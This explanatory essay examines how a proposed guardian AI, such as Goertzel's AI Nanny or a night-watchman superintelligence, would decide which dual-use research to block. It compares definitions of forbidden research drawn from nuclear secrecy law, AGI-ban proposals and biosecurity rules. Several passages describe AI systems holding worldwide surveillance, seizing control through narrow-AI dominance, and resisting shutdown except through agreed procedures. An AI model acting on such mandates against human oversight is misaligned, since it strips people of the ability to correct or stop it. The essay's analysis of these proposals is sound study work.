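# Deciding which research a guardian AI should treat as dangerous

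## What a guardian AI would be told to prevent

A guardian AI is a proposed AI system with the authority and power to prevent the development of catastrophic technology anywhere in the world, meaning technology that could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from a small literature of essays, forum posts and a few academic papers. Their writers mostly fear engineered diseases, self-replicating machines or an AI more capable than any human, and doubt that governments would act in time. The best-known version is the "AI Nanny" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011).

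A guardian would have to decide, project by project, what to stop. Among millions of other projects, its surveillance might show a laboratory studying how a virus spreads, a chemist assembling molecules into a moving part and a company training a larger AI model than last year's. The guardian's mandate is the set of written goals and limits that define what it must prevent. In Goertzel's design, only one sentence of the mandate deals with technology, and it requires the Nanny to block "technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals". The Nanny would have to decide from that sentence whether to stop the virologist, the chemist or the company.

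Much of the difficulty lies in dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. A locksmith who publishes a weakness in a common lock helps the manufacturer fix it, but also helps burglars open the lock. A guardian AI can make two kinds of mistake when it sorts such research. Over-blocking means stopping research that was not dangerous, as when a spam filter discards a message from the hospital. Under-blocking means allowing research that was dangerous, as when the filter delivers a forged message from the bank. Making the filter stricter usually means losing more real messages. For a guardian, the two mistakes also differ in the harm they do, since one missed project might kill everyone, while the harm from wrongly stopped projects builds up slowly as medicines and machines go undeveloped.

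### The argument for preventing some discoveries

Criminal law mostly applies only after somebody has misused a technology, or at least prepared to. The main source of the case for stepping in earlier is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. He hypothesises that at some level of technological development, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left the "semi-anarchic default condition", roughly a world with little capacity for preventive policing or global governance. One of his examples is do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions of people.

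Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his commentary *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, shows what prevention might involve. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard, having worked out nuclear fission, had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement made a nuclear bomb. Governments might then have banned all nuclear physics research, or tried to eliminate all glass, metal and sources of electric current.

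The example supports prevention, because no police force could catch every person with a battery after the recipe got out. It helps much less in deciding where to put the line. Szilard's work would have looked like ordinary physics until the discovery, and afterward the ingredients would have been too common to control. To guard against such surprises, a guardian would have to forbid a whole science on the chance that something in it was lethal, which is over-blocking on a very large scale. The hypothesis also describes only what would follow if the urn held a black ball, and the easy bomb is a counterfactual, so neither shows which fields a guardian should worry about.

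Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, had already given a reason to doubt that prevention is the right tool. When computer viruses, which are self-replicating and destructive, first appeared, people feared that they would wreck computer networks. Defences developed alongside them, and Kurzweil put the damage at far less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from the computers and networks that carry them. He granted that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, but thought that this strengthened his case, since a lethal threat would provoke a far more vigorous response. He and Bostrom disagree about whether defence keeps up with every technology or only with most of them. A good average record is weak evidence about the single exception that Bostrom has in mind, and computer viruses are an easy test case because the defenders could fail many times while they learned.

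### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil was answering Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up research on self-replicating technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy called this relinquishment. Kurzweil accepted the term but disagreed about how broadly to apply it. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to renounce all modern technology, and Joy would have abandoned certain broad fields. Kurzweil defended "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous capabilities and carry on with the rest of their field.

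He rejected the broader ban for two main reasons. The first was that the same work produces both the benefits and the dangers. Biotechnology had produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, but he expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. Nanotechnology could hardly be shut down as a field, since it grew out of a trend toward miniaturisation that ran through countless projects with different aims. The second reason was that a ban on a broad area would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the people least likely to use it responsibly.

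Kurzweil's examples of a finer line came from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, had proposed that researchers give up building physical entities that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil also mentioned a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. In the alternative, which the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the "broadcast architecture", each device would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Both rules depend on a physical property of the device, which an inspector could in principle check without judging what the designer intended or what might happen later.

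The broadcast architecture does not work for living things, as Kurzweil noted, because organisms carry their own genetic code. A restriction that works in one field may therefore be useless in the next, so somebody has to decide how broad the restrictions should be in each. Kurzweil said in 2000 that this question of breadth was the point on which he and Joy differed. In his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, in a passage that Goertzel quotes, he called "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable" the hardest issue to resolve, though he believed people could do it.

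Goertzel doubted that regulators could enforce a selective ban. He argued that they are slow and unsophisticated, and that enforcement gets harder every year because advances in technology let people do more damage with less money and education. He thought only something like an AI Nanny could "guide and enforce the relinquishment". But enforcing a ban is a separate problem from deciding exactly what it should cover. An AI with constant, pervasive surveillance could enforce a rule against free-living replicators if someone had written one. Where no rule exists, the AI would have to invent it, and Goertzel's reply gives no reason to think a machine would find it easy to draw a line that eluded Kurzweil.

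The philosopher Max More objected to the enforcement itself. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, his reply to Joy, he called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and argued that coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". He conceded that Kurzweil's fine-grained version could at least reduce the dangers.

### The AI Nanny's goals

Goertzel imagines a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, although his yardstick is generous: perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance of the whole world, online and physical. It would control a very large force of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals, of which he lists seven:

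1. A strong inhibition against changing its own goals.
2. A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence.
3. A duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. A duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. A duty to stop technologies that would threaten its pursuit of the other goals.
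6. A strong inhibition against doing things whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew beforehand.
7. A duty to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its goals.

The fifth goal doesn't specify any technology. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel gives the destructive potential of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology as a reason humanity might want a Nanny. The 2011 list of goals doesn't mention them, so readers have to interpret the fifth goal in light of the other six to work out what the Nanny would forbid.

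An engineered plague falls under the Nanny's mandate because it would defeat the goal of abolishing disease and involuntary death. Human extinction is not on the list, but the Nanny would prevent it for the same reason. AI research is harder to classify. A rival system that seized power would make an orderly handover impossible, so the third goal gives the Nanny grounds to stop people from building one. But the third goal also requires that a more intelligent AI exist within 200 years, and Goertzel expects those years of protected research to teach people how to launch it well. The Nanny would therefore have to permit, and perhaps encourage, research in the field most likely to produce its rival, but its mandate doesn't specify which research in that field to allow.

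The wording also bans research that threatens the Nanny's ability to do its job, so it protects the Nanny itself and could cover research that endangers nobody. LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum where people discuss AI risk, paraphrases the goal as preventing any technological development "that would hinder it". This small change in phrasing makes the ban much broader, because a technology can hinder the Nanny without threatening it. The paraphrase also omits the reference to the Nanny's other goals.

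Only the sixth and seventh goals limit which research the Nanny could stop. A strong majority of humanity would presumably oppose an end to cancer research, so the sixth goal protects work the public knows and values. It gives much less protection to an obscure laboratory, because hardly anyone would have a view about its closure. The seventh lets a scientist argue that the Nanny has misunderstood its instructions. Goertzel admits that the Nanny might misread this goal too, and he calls the precise specification of goals "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He also describes his list as a simplified and idealised sketch of a class of systems, so it would be unfair to read it as strictly as a statute, but he doesn't accompany it with a more exact statement of the technology goal.

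He does address a related worry, that the Nanny might fail to recognise a dangerous invention by somebody cleverer than itself. He answers that the Nanny would be significantly smarter than people, and compares it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. That may be enough for the Nanny to understand the invention. But the supervisor still needs to know which of the chimps' activities to stop, and intelligence alone does not settle that when the instructions leave it open.

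Goertzel rests the whole proposal on five premises, four of them empirical. Halting the advance of technology is impracticable. Individuals and groups will be able to do ever greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Humans will become less and less capable of monitoring technology worldwide and heading off disasters. And a Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence races beyond human understanding and remakes the world. The fifth premise is a value judgement: a permanent or very long constraint on new technology would be undesirable. (The 2012 paper is looser on this point and includes a Nanny designed to hold off the Singularity for ever.)

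The sorting problem arises from the value judgement and the goal of abolishing disease and scarcity. Goertzel wants a guardian that lets nearly all research continue, so it needs a criterion for deciding what to stop. It would not need one if its orders were to stop all research.

His fourth premise has drawn the most direct objection. According to LessWrong's summary, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals remain good for humanity however capable it becomes. Goertzel thinks the Nanny avoids the worst of these problems because it does not rewrite itself. That is a fair answer about keeping goals stable, but it does not help with stating them. A one-sentence ban on threatening technologies works only if the machine already understands fairly well what people would count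 as a threat.

### Two designs with other limits

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin rejects a superintelligent guardian because it would bring back all the control problems it was meant to postpone. He would build the guardian from narrow AI, systems that outperform humans at particular tasks but lack general intelligence. In his scenario, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower gains a decisive advantage from such systems and uses it to take over the world. It then sets up a global surveillance system, the "AI police", and either bans advanced AI research or lets it advance slowly along some safe path. Turchin presents this as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, but he says it could be dangerous and immoral and "is not what we recommend".

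The AI police would control sources of global risk, including biological risks, nuclear weapons and unauthorised AI research. Turchin assumes that a ban on creating superintelligence is already in place, so the machine only has to find the people who are breaking it. It would have monitoring instruments in every research centre with the relevant capability, and it would look for signs of dangerous activity, "like smoke as a sign of fire". A system could do this even if it could not work out where a line of research was heading. Whoever governs after the takeover would decide which research is authorised, and Turchin warns that such a government might be totalitarian or corrupt.

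Warning signs may not reliably identify dangerous dual-use research. Turchin's precedent is New Orleans, where police used Palantir software to identify potential criminals from their social network activity and then watched them more closely. A virologist working on a vaccine and a terrorist planning an attack may read the same papers and order some of the same supplies, so a system trained on such signs about people and their contacts would tend to flag both.

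A more recent proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow task of keeping world peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, the minimal government that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous, which does little besides protect people from violence and theft. The author, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), assumes that researchers have largely solved that problem, and pictures the ASI as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

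The night-watchman would stop countries from invading one another, and would stop genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. It would prevent or audit rival superintelligences, and resist attempts to shut it down or alter its aims except through procedures agreed in advance. It would also prevent premature claims to outer space, the permanent entrenchment of a political order, and underhanded negotiating tactics such as extortion. Nation-states would still handle single murders and small disputes. If the night-watchman's duties were unclear, an agreed process, perhaps a panel of humans, would interpret them.

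Most of these duties concern acts, so a terrorist who releases a virus breaks the peace but a scientist who studied it beforehand does not. This mandate is therefore far more permissive of research than Goertzel's fifth goal, except in AI, where the night-watchman could step in before a rival system existed. The guardian can be this permissive only if it catches attacks in time. The author guesses that watching for bioterrorism is trickier than watching for invasions but "ultimately not that hard". If that guess is wrong, the guardian has to intervene earlier, when an attack is being prepared and eventually during the research that makes one possible, which raises the dual-use problem again.

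Readers of the post questioned the breadth of the list. One objected that "keeping the peace" is ambiguous and that no major power would give up so much of its freedom of action. Another, who had independently come up with a similar design called "Guardian AI", would have it prevent only powerful self-improving AI and self-replicating weapons, which include biological weapons now and perhaps nanotechnology later. According to another comment, a short list like this might even justify wider searches, because people could wipe an AI inspector's memory of everything except its report on the banned subject. A sceptic replied that by default nobody would trust a promise to do this, and that once a power to search exists, people are tempted to use it for other things.

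Of these mandates, the two-item list comes closest to Kurzweil's idea of a fine grain, because replication is a property an inspector can look for. Whether something is a weapon, however, depends partly on its effect and partly on someone's purpose. For example, some vaccines contain live, weakened viruses that replicate in the body, but their effect and purpose distinguish them from weapons.

### Evidence from neighbouring cases

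No guardian AI exists to observe, so any account of how its mandate would work has to rely on analogy. The proposals describe what their authors would want a guardian to do, but they include no test of any boundary against a set of real projects, even on paper.

Human rules on dangerous research are better evidence, because committees and funding agencies have had to apply them to actual experiments. But these reviewers have an easier job than a guardian would. A review committee usually deals with a scientist who has asked permission and can answer questions, while a guardian would also be looking for people who hide their work. A guardian's refusal would apply everywhere, whereas a committee's refusal binds an institution or a country, and a later committee can reverse it.

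Draft treaties on superintelligence come closer in scale, and they must define forbidden AI work in words that governments could sign. But their drafters need limits that rival states can verify, and may choose a crude measure because inspectors can count it. A guardian with worldwide surveillance could apply a subtler test, though outsiders would find it harder to check.

Researchers can count errors in large numbers only in the safeguards on present AI models. Many of these safeguards are classifiers, models that read a request or an answer and block it if they place it in a forbidden category. A biologist whose question is wrongly blocked can rephrase it, ask a colleague or use another model, and then go ahead with her experiment. A guardian would classify laboratories instead of text, so the same mistake would stop the experiment itself, and she would have nowhere else to take it.

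## Ways to define forbidden research

A boundary test is a rule for deciding whether a project is permitted or forbidden. Examples include the Foresight Institute's ban on free-living replicators and Goertzel's sentence about threatening technologies.

Regulators can define forbidden research by named items, subject matter, a measured quantity, the type of experiment, the expected outcome or the researcher's intent. Real rules often mix these six tests, but their faults are easier to see one at a time. Three hypothetical projects can illustrate them. In the first, virologists study how a virus might escape an existing vaccine, so that they can update the vaccine in time. In the second, computer scientists look for a way to train an AI model to the same ability with half the computation. In the third, chemists design molecules that assemble themselves into a tiny container for carrying a drug.

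### Lists of named items

A list of dangerous items is the easiest test to apply. A customs officer can stop a listed item before anybody uses it, without understanding what it is for. To check the virologists, a regulator would only need to know which virus they had ordered. But a list can contain only what somebody has already recognised as dangerous. Nobody could have listed the chemists' container, because it did not exist until they designed it. A list also catches harmless work on a dangerous item, such as developing a quick diagnostic test for a listed virus.

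A precise list of what is forbidden can still fail to prevent the harm it targets. One example, the former US ban on assault weapons, comes from the comments on *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), a LessWrong post by the lawyer Katalina Hernández. The ban named particular models and also described forbidden characteristics, including magazines that held more than ten rounds. One commenter, a gun owner, argued that it largely failed to reduce gun violence because much of it dealt with how military a rifle looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. This is one person's view and not a study of the ban, but any list could fail in the same way if its items are only loosely connected to the harm.

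Lists also go out of date when somebody invents something dangerous that they don't cover. A guardian AI could add a new item within minutes, far faster than a legislature, but it would still need some other test to decide what to add.

### Subject matter and "born secret" information

A subject-matter category covers everything in a field, whatever the project. The clearest example is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* begins the Act's history with scientists deciding for themselves what to withhold. In 1940, before the United States entered the war, American physicists began to hold back papers on nuclear fission that might help Germany. One of these papers showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists had made similar measurements, got them wrong and ignored graphite for the rest of the war. The American physicists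 judged each paper by what a reader might do with it, and in this case they seem to have judged well.

After Hiroshima, Congress wanted firmer rules. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, left basic scientific information free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators struggled to separate the two, so the final Act controlled both. Its category of Restricted Data covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it for power.

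Information that fitted the definition was secret from the moment it existed, without an official having to mark it, so people called it "born secret" or "born classified". The rule covered even information produced by someone who worked privately and had never seen a government document. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the government last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001.

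Such a category is useful to a guardian because it requires very little information about a project and applies from the first idea, and a researcher cannot escape it by changing a detail of the design. But it misses dangers that arise in other fields, and it blocks a lot of harmless research. According to an encyclopedia entry that PrivacyTools hosts, early nuclear scientists were afraid of breaking the Act by accident because they often could not tell what they were allowed to publish or even discuss. Advisers urged the Atomic Energy Commission to publish detailed catalogues of what was not restricted.

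The category also had to change as people found peaceful uses for nuclear research. Congress revised the Act in 1954 to make room for a civilian nuclear industry, which required giving private companies access to some Restricted Data. For newer methods of separating isotopes, the Department of Energy eventually left research unclassified until it showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. The encyclopedia entry describes this information as classified at "adolescence". Waiting leaves most of the early research unrestricted, but by the time officials classify the work, the researchers already know most of what the rule is meant to protect.

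### The *Progressive* case and secret patents

In 1979 a magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details. The department answered that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data, and the government went to court. The magazine argued that everything in the article was available to any diligent reader. The government replied that public facts could become dangerous, and therefore restricted, once someone combined them.

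In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication, writing that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large and sophisticated industry, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He based his decision largely on a "disparity of risk", because wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later and a nuclear war could not.

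A guardian AI would face the same disparity between over-blocking and under-blocking, and Warren's argument has no obvious limit. If the worst case is extinction, even a small chance of it outweighs almost any loss to science, so the guardian could justify blocking nearly all research. In 1979 the Act confined the argument to nuclear data, although Warren said he would have granted the injunction even without a statute. He also admitted that experts he considered wise and patriotic had given him opposite opinions.

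Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979), the Minnesota public radio network, that the injunction also barred him from giving any clue to the article's contents, even by confirming or denying what others had already published. As the secret got out, the magazine argued that newly published articles had made the injunction pointless, a claim the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin set out in a second ruling that year, also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The government eventually dropped the case as moot, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether information can be born secret.

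US officials use subject matter to select patent applications for security review, then decide whether to keep them secret based on the harm they expect from disclosure. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office sends applications in fields that interest the defence agencies to those agencies for review. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must impose a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention.

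The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), called this standard "subjective and absolute" and found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. As one example, it cited a Navy lawyer's 1950 testimony that a patent application for the Navy's wartime ship paint, which kept hulls clean for 18 months, would deserve a secrecy order. Years later the Navy developed a paint that could work for up to five years, patented it without a secrecy order and advertised it to commercial buyers. Orders could also remain in force after the reason for them had gone. The Air Force declassified a kind of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the order on its patent application remained until February 1975.

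Few inventors receive such an order. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number at about 50 out of 600,000 applications a year. Patent office figures that Aftergood maintains vary more, with 45 new orders in the 2020 fiscal year and 356 in 2024, when 6,471 were in force. According to FAS, the government had not released its criteria as of the 2018 figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these orders are mistakes. A guardian's mistakes would do more harm, because it would stop the work itself, while both kinds of nuclear-age secrecy restrict what people may disclose.

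### Measurable thresholds

A threshold forbids anything above a certain number. Hernández takes her model from nuclear arms control and cites limits of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. International inspectors use the amounts of material as a benchmark, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export-control arrangement, so neither is a treaty ban. They still show that rival governments can agree on a number.

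A numerical limit works only if someone can measure the quantity before the harm occurs and the quantity tracks the danger. A limit on plutonium meets both conditions, and it goes out of date slowly because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change. It is harder to set such limits for AI. A campaigner who replied to Hernández's post on Substack proposed three: 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in training, and an expected score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The campaigner conceded that these might be far too strict, or too loose if better methods one day let people train a superintelligence on a desktop computer.

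A limit on size will catch a large model with a harmless purpose and miss a project that stays just below the limit. It is hard to think of a suitable number for the virologists, because they could measure how well an altered virus escapes the vaccine only after they had made one.

### Types of experiment

Regulators can describe the kind of experiment they are worried about instead of naming the material. They need only the research plan, so they can act before the work starts, and the description still applies when a new virus appears. The NSABB, an American biosecurity advisory board, drew up seven such categories in 2007. One covers work that disrupts immunity or the effectiveness of an immunisation "without clinical and/or agricultural justification".

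The virologists' project fits the first half of that description almost exactly. Whether the rule forbids it depends on the second half, which makes an exception based on the reason for the work. Without that exception, the rule would stop a good deal of vaccine research, since finding out how a vaccine fails is part of improving it. But the exception requires a reviewer to judge whether the justification is good enough, as well as whether the experiment fits the description.

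Descriptions of this kind are also hard to transfer between fields. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, tried to adapt the seven categories to AI. Their counterpart to disrupting immunity is the claim that language models have outpaced countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software. That may well be true, but it describes a whole technology, so an inspector could not use it to tell one experiment from another. They then propose that powerful generative AI research as such should count as dual-use research of concern, which is again a subject-matter category.

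A more specific definition appears in a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the race to superintelligence. The treaty's *Article VIII* restricts improvements to the methods for making frontier models, the most capable AI systems, if those improvements would make a model more capable or more efficient to develop or use. This clearly covers the computer scientists' project. The article also restricts research into kinds of AI "beyond machine learning", a catch-all for methods nobody has described yet. It lets an international body revise the categories, evidently because the drafters expected the descriptions to become outdated.

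### Outcome tests and the case against them

An outcome test sorts projects by what they would lead to. It appeals for use in a guardian because it refers directly to the outcome everybody wants to prevent, doesn't become obsolete when the technology changes, and would cover dangers that no list or category had anticipated. Hernández's post makes the strongest case against relying on it. She was writing about proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do anything a person can, and she kept finding definitions like "whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction".

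She argues that legislators should ban precursors, meaning the materials, capabilities or steps that come before the dangerous technology and that an inspector can identify before the harm occurs. If the law defined the forbidden thing only by the final catastrophe, she says, nobody could show that a company had broken the law until the catastrophe had happened, when no one would be left to enforce it. Her examples for AI are the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive systematically, though she offers them only as illustrations.

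She points out that other laws apply without proof of a bad outcome or a bad motive. European data protection authorities can fine a company for poor security even if nobody deliberately broke in, and American export law punishes unlicensed sales of restricted software regardless of intent. Her third example, European product liability, is weaker because a manufacturer that took every care can be liable for a defective product, but only after the product has hurt somebody.

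In an earlier LessWrong post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT wondered whether the difficulty of defining AGI matters much in practice, since the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernández answers that society can survive a court confusing murder with manslaughter. She also expects companies to exploit any vagueness, as multinationals do with tax law. By her rough estimate, they get away with about 80% of what the law was meant to prevent while staying within its letter, which is too much avoidance for a ban meant to prevent extinction.

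Her central argument proves a little less than she claims. The definition she attacks covers projects that "could" lead to extinction, so a project can meet it long before any extinction happens, and a regulator can act on a forecast. For instance, the definition of dual-use research that Grinbaum and Adomaitis take from a 2004 American report covers work that "could reasonably lead to" a threat to public health, and reviewers can apply those words to a plan. But nobody can prove the forecast right or wrong beforehand. In court this favours the company, whose lawyers can dispute every prediction, while under a guardian AI it would favour the guardian, because researchers could not refute a prediction from a machine that understood their work better than they did.

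A rule based on precursors still depends on a forecast. To decide that 8 kg of plutonium mattered, someone had to ask what it could become. But the drafters make that judgement once, in public, and inspectors then only have to weigh the plutonium.

### Replies to Hernández

The most direct reply to Hernández was that she had misdescribed her opponents. One commenter said that most proposals for a ban already rely on training computation or chip restrictions, and that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a ban on owning more than eight top-of-the-line AI chips. Hernández conceded that her claim was probably too broad. She had in mind campaigns and public outreach, which talk about preventing extinction but leave out the details.

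Another commenter asked why campaigners should supply the details. People argued for the assault weapons ban under that name, and the Act defined the models and magazines, so perhaps a slogan doesn't need to be legally precise. Hernández agreed that campaigners could concentrate on extinction, but said they need an answer when a lawmaker asks exactly what to prohibit. This division of labour seems reasonable for ordinary legislation, but it doesn't help with a guardian AI whose designers put a slogan straight into its mandate, because no legislature would later define the slogan's terms.

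Some readers defended vagueness. The critic of the assault weapons ban wanted the United States and China to publish a long list of forbidden activities, add that any new route to superintelligence was forbidden too, and threaten a joint military strike. In this view, the leaders' determination matters more than the drafting. Hernández thought a ban would fail this way, because companies would tell their lawyers to find a way around the text. But a commenter who works in Tokyo said that Japan's tax authority punishes companies that exploit loopholes against the spirit of the law, and that its published explanations of its approach do not bind it if somebody abuses them. The commenter credited the authority's professionalism for keeping this from becoming arbitrary. Hernández worried that companies would move their riskiest work abroad. A guardian with worldwide reach would not have that problem,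 but it would face the greater one of earning the trust that the Japanese officials apparently enjoy.

One reader proposed reversing the definition, so that every AI system would count as AGI unless it was verifiably incapable, for example because its makers had trained it only on protein structures. Somebody objected that by the same logic a glass of tap water might count as a nuclear weapon. A further reply pointed out that people can safely rule out whole classes of objects, such as anything made to a 1925 design. Another commenter preferred to start with a deliberately overbroad ban and narrow it as knowledge improved. Both proposals would block too much at first and depend on someone later narrowing the restrictions, which can be slow, as the secrecy order on the radar tiles suggests.

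Two comments raise doubts about precursor rules. One reader of the LessWrong post denied that nuclear non-proliferation had succeeded, citing near misses and rogue states with nuclear bombs. The other comment was that Szilard and Albert Einstein could see that fission was dangerous but could not have written detailed rules for centrifuges, because nobody yet knew which steps would matter. Precursor rules work well for technologies that people already understand, but a guardian's hardest cases would be technologies that nobody has built.

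### The researcher's intent

Forbidden research could be defined by the researcher's intent, which is how most people would distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist. An intent test would rarely need updating, since wanting to kill people means the same thing in every decade, and it would leave nearly all scientists alone. But investigators usually have to infer intent from outward signs, like those Turchin's AI police would watch for, and a careful liar can avoid giving such signs.

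Stated purposes are weak evidence because researchers can revise them. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recall the 2005 study that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Its authors described their motive as "historical curiosity", and in a late revision of the paper they added that the study's fundamental purpose was to protect public health. Both statements may have been sincere, but a reviewer who relied on the second would have been relying on a sentence written after the work was done.

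In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren dealt with intent by, in effect, predicting what the article would do instead of asking what the editors wanted. The Atomic Energy Act forbade disclosing Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it would injure the United States or help a foreign country. Knoll, the magazine's editor, swore that he was totally convinced publication would benefit the country. Based on the article and the documents in the case, Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe otherwise.

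The largest gap in an intent test is that a guardian AI looking only for malice would not prevent catastrophes that well-meaning people cause by accident. Virologists might create a dangerous virus while trying to develop a better vaccine, and a company that builds an uncontrollable AI will probably have hoped to cure diseases with it.

### Three projects under six tests

Each verdict below depends on the rule in the left-hand column. The virus is not yet on any list, and the chemists' container cannot copy itself.

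| Test and assumed rule | Vaccine-escape study | More efficient AI training | Self-assembling drug container |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named items:** a list of known dangerous viruses, AI models and machines | Permitted | Permitted; the method is new | Permitted; the structure is new |
| **Subject matter:** pathogens, advanced AI, molecular machines | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Threshold:** a set degree of vaccine escape, amount of training computation or number of self-made copies | Unknown until the experiment is over | Permitted; it uses less computation | Permitted; it makes no copies |
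| **Type of experiment:** weakening a vaccine's effect, making AI training more efficient, building self-replicators | Forbidden, unless the rule excuses clinical work | Forbidden | Permitted |
| **Outcome:** could reasonably lead to a catastrophe | Disputed | Disputed | Probably permitted |
| **Intent:** the researchers mean to cause harm | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The subject-matter test forbids all three projects and the intent test permits all three, so neither helps a guardian tell them apart. The definitions conflict most over the training method. The computation threshold permits it because it uses little computation, but if it works, other people can use it to build a model with forbidden abilities while staying under the limit. *Article VIII* closes this gap by restricting efficiency research directly, but it also restricts work that would only reduce the electricity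 bill of an ordinary chatbot.

The disagreement over the vaccine study comes from missing information. The threshold and outcome tests both depend on a result that nobody has until the virologists do the experiment, while the description of the experiment is available beforehand but fits good and bad projects alike. The container is the easiest of the three cases, but even there the verdict can depend on one word. If the mandate used "self-assembling" where "self-replicating" was meant, the guardian would have to stop the chemists. The same wording would also cover soap, whose molecules form tiny spheres in water on their own.

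A guardian could combine the tests by using subject matter to select projects and then judging each one's likely outcome, as the patent office and the defence agencies do between them. It would then not have to investigate every laboratory in the world. But the final decision would still depend on a disputed forecast, and the guardian would miss dangerous projects in fields that nobody thought to include.

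## Dangerous biology, from lists of pathogens to lists of outcomes

American officials have tried most of these tests on biology since the 1990s, and have rewritten their definition of dangerous research about half a dozen times. No other field has such a long record of applying a written definition to real projects. Most of the rules determine only what the federal government will fund, so they are much weaker than a guardian AI's veto. Mistakes in these rules are also easier to study, because the affected scientists can complain in public.

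### The select-agent list

In 1996 Congress told the health department to list the microbes and toxins that could threaten public health, and to regulate how laboratories transfer them. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, legislators worried about how easily people could get hold of such organisms. The listed microbes and toxins became known as select agents. After someone mailed anthrax spores in the autumn of 2001, Congress strengthened the rules with the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002. The health and agriculture departments now maintain the list, which includes smallpox and, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, some synthetic genetic material.

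The PATRIOT Act, as the National Academies summarised it, added a ban on possessing any biological agent for an "inappropriate reason" and barred certain "restricted persons" from possessing or shipping listed agents. These rules mostly concern who holds an organism and why, and they give no general way to tell safe experiments from dangerous ones.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for signs that the two laws had damaged legitimate science by comparing research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus published before and after the laws. The main effect it found was a roughly two- to five-fold increase in cost, measured by the number of papers per million dollars of funding (CMU Portugal, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act*). Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The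 Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that $1 million had produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and only 3 afterward. The laws also restricted international collaboration, though Discover reported that they did not seem to deter new scientists from entering the field.

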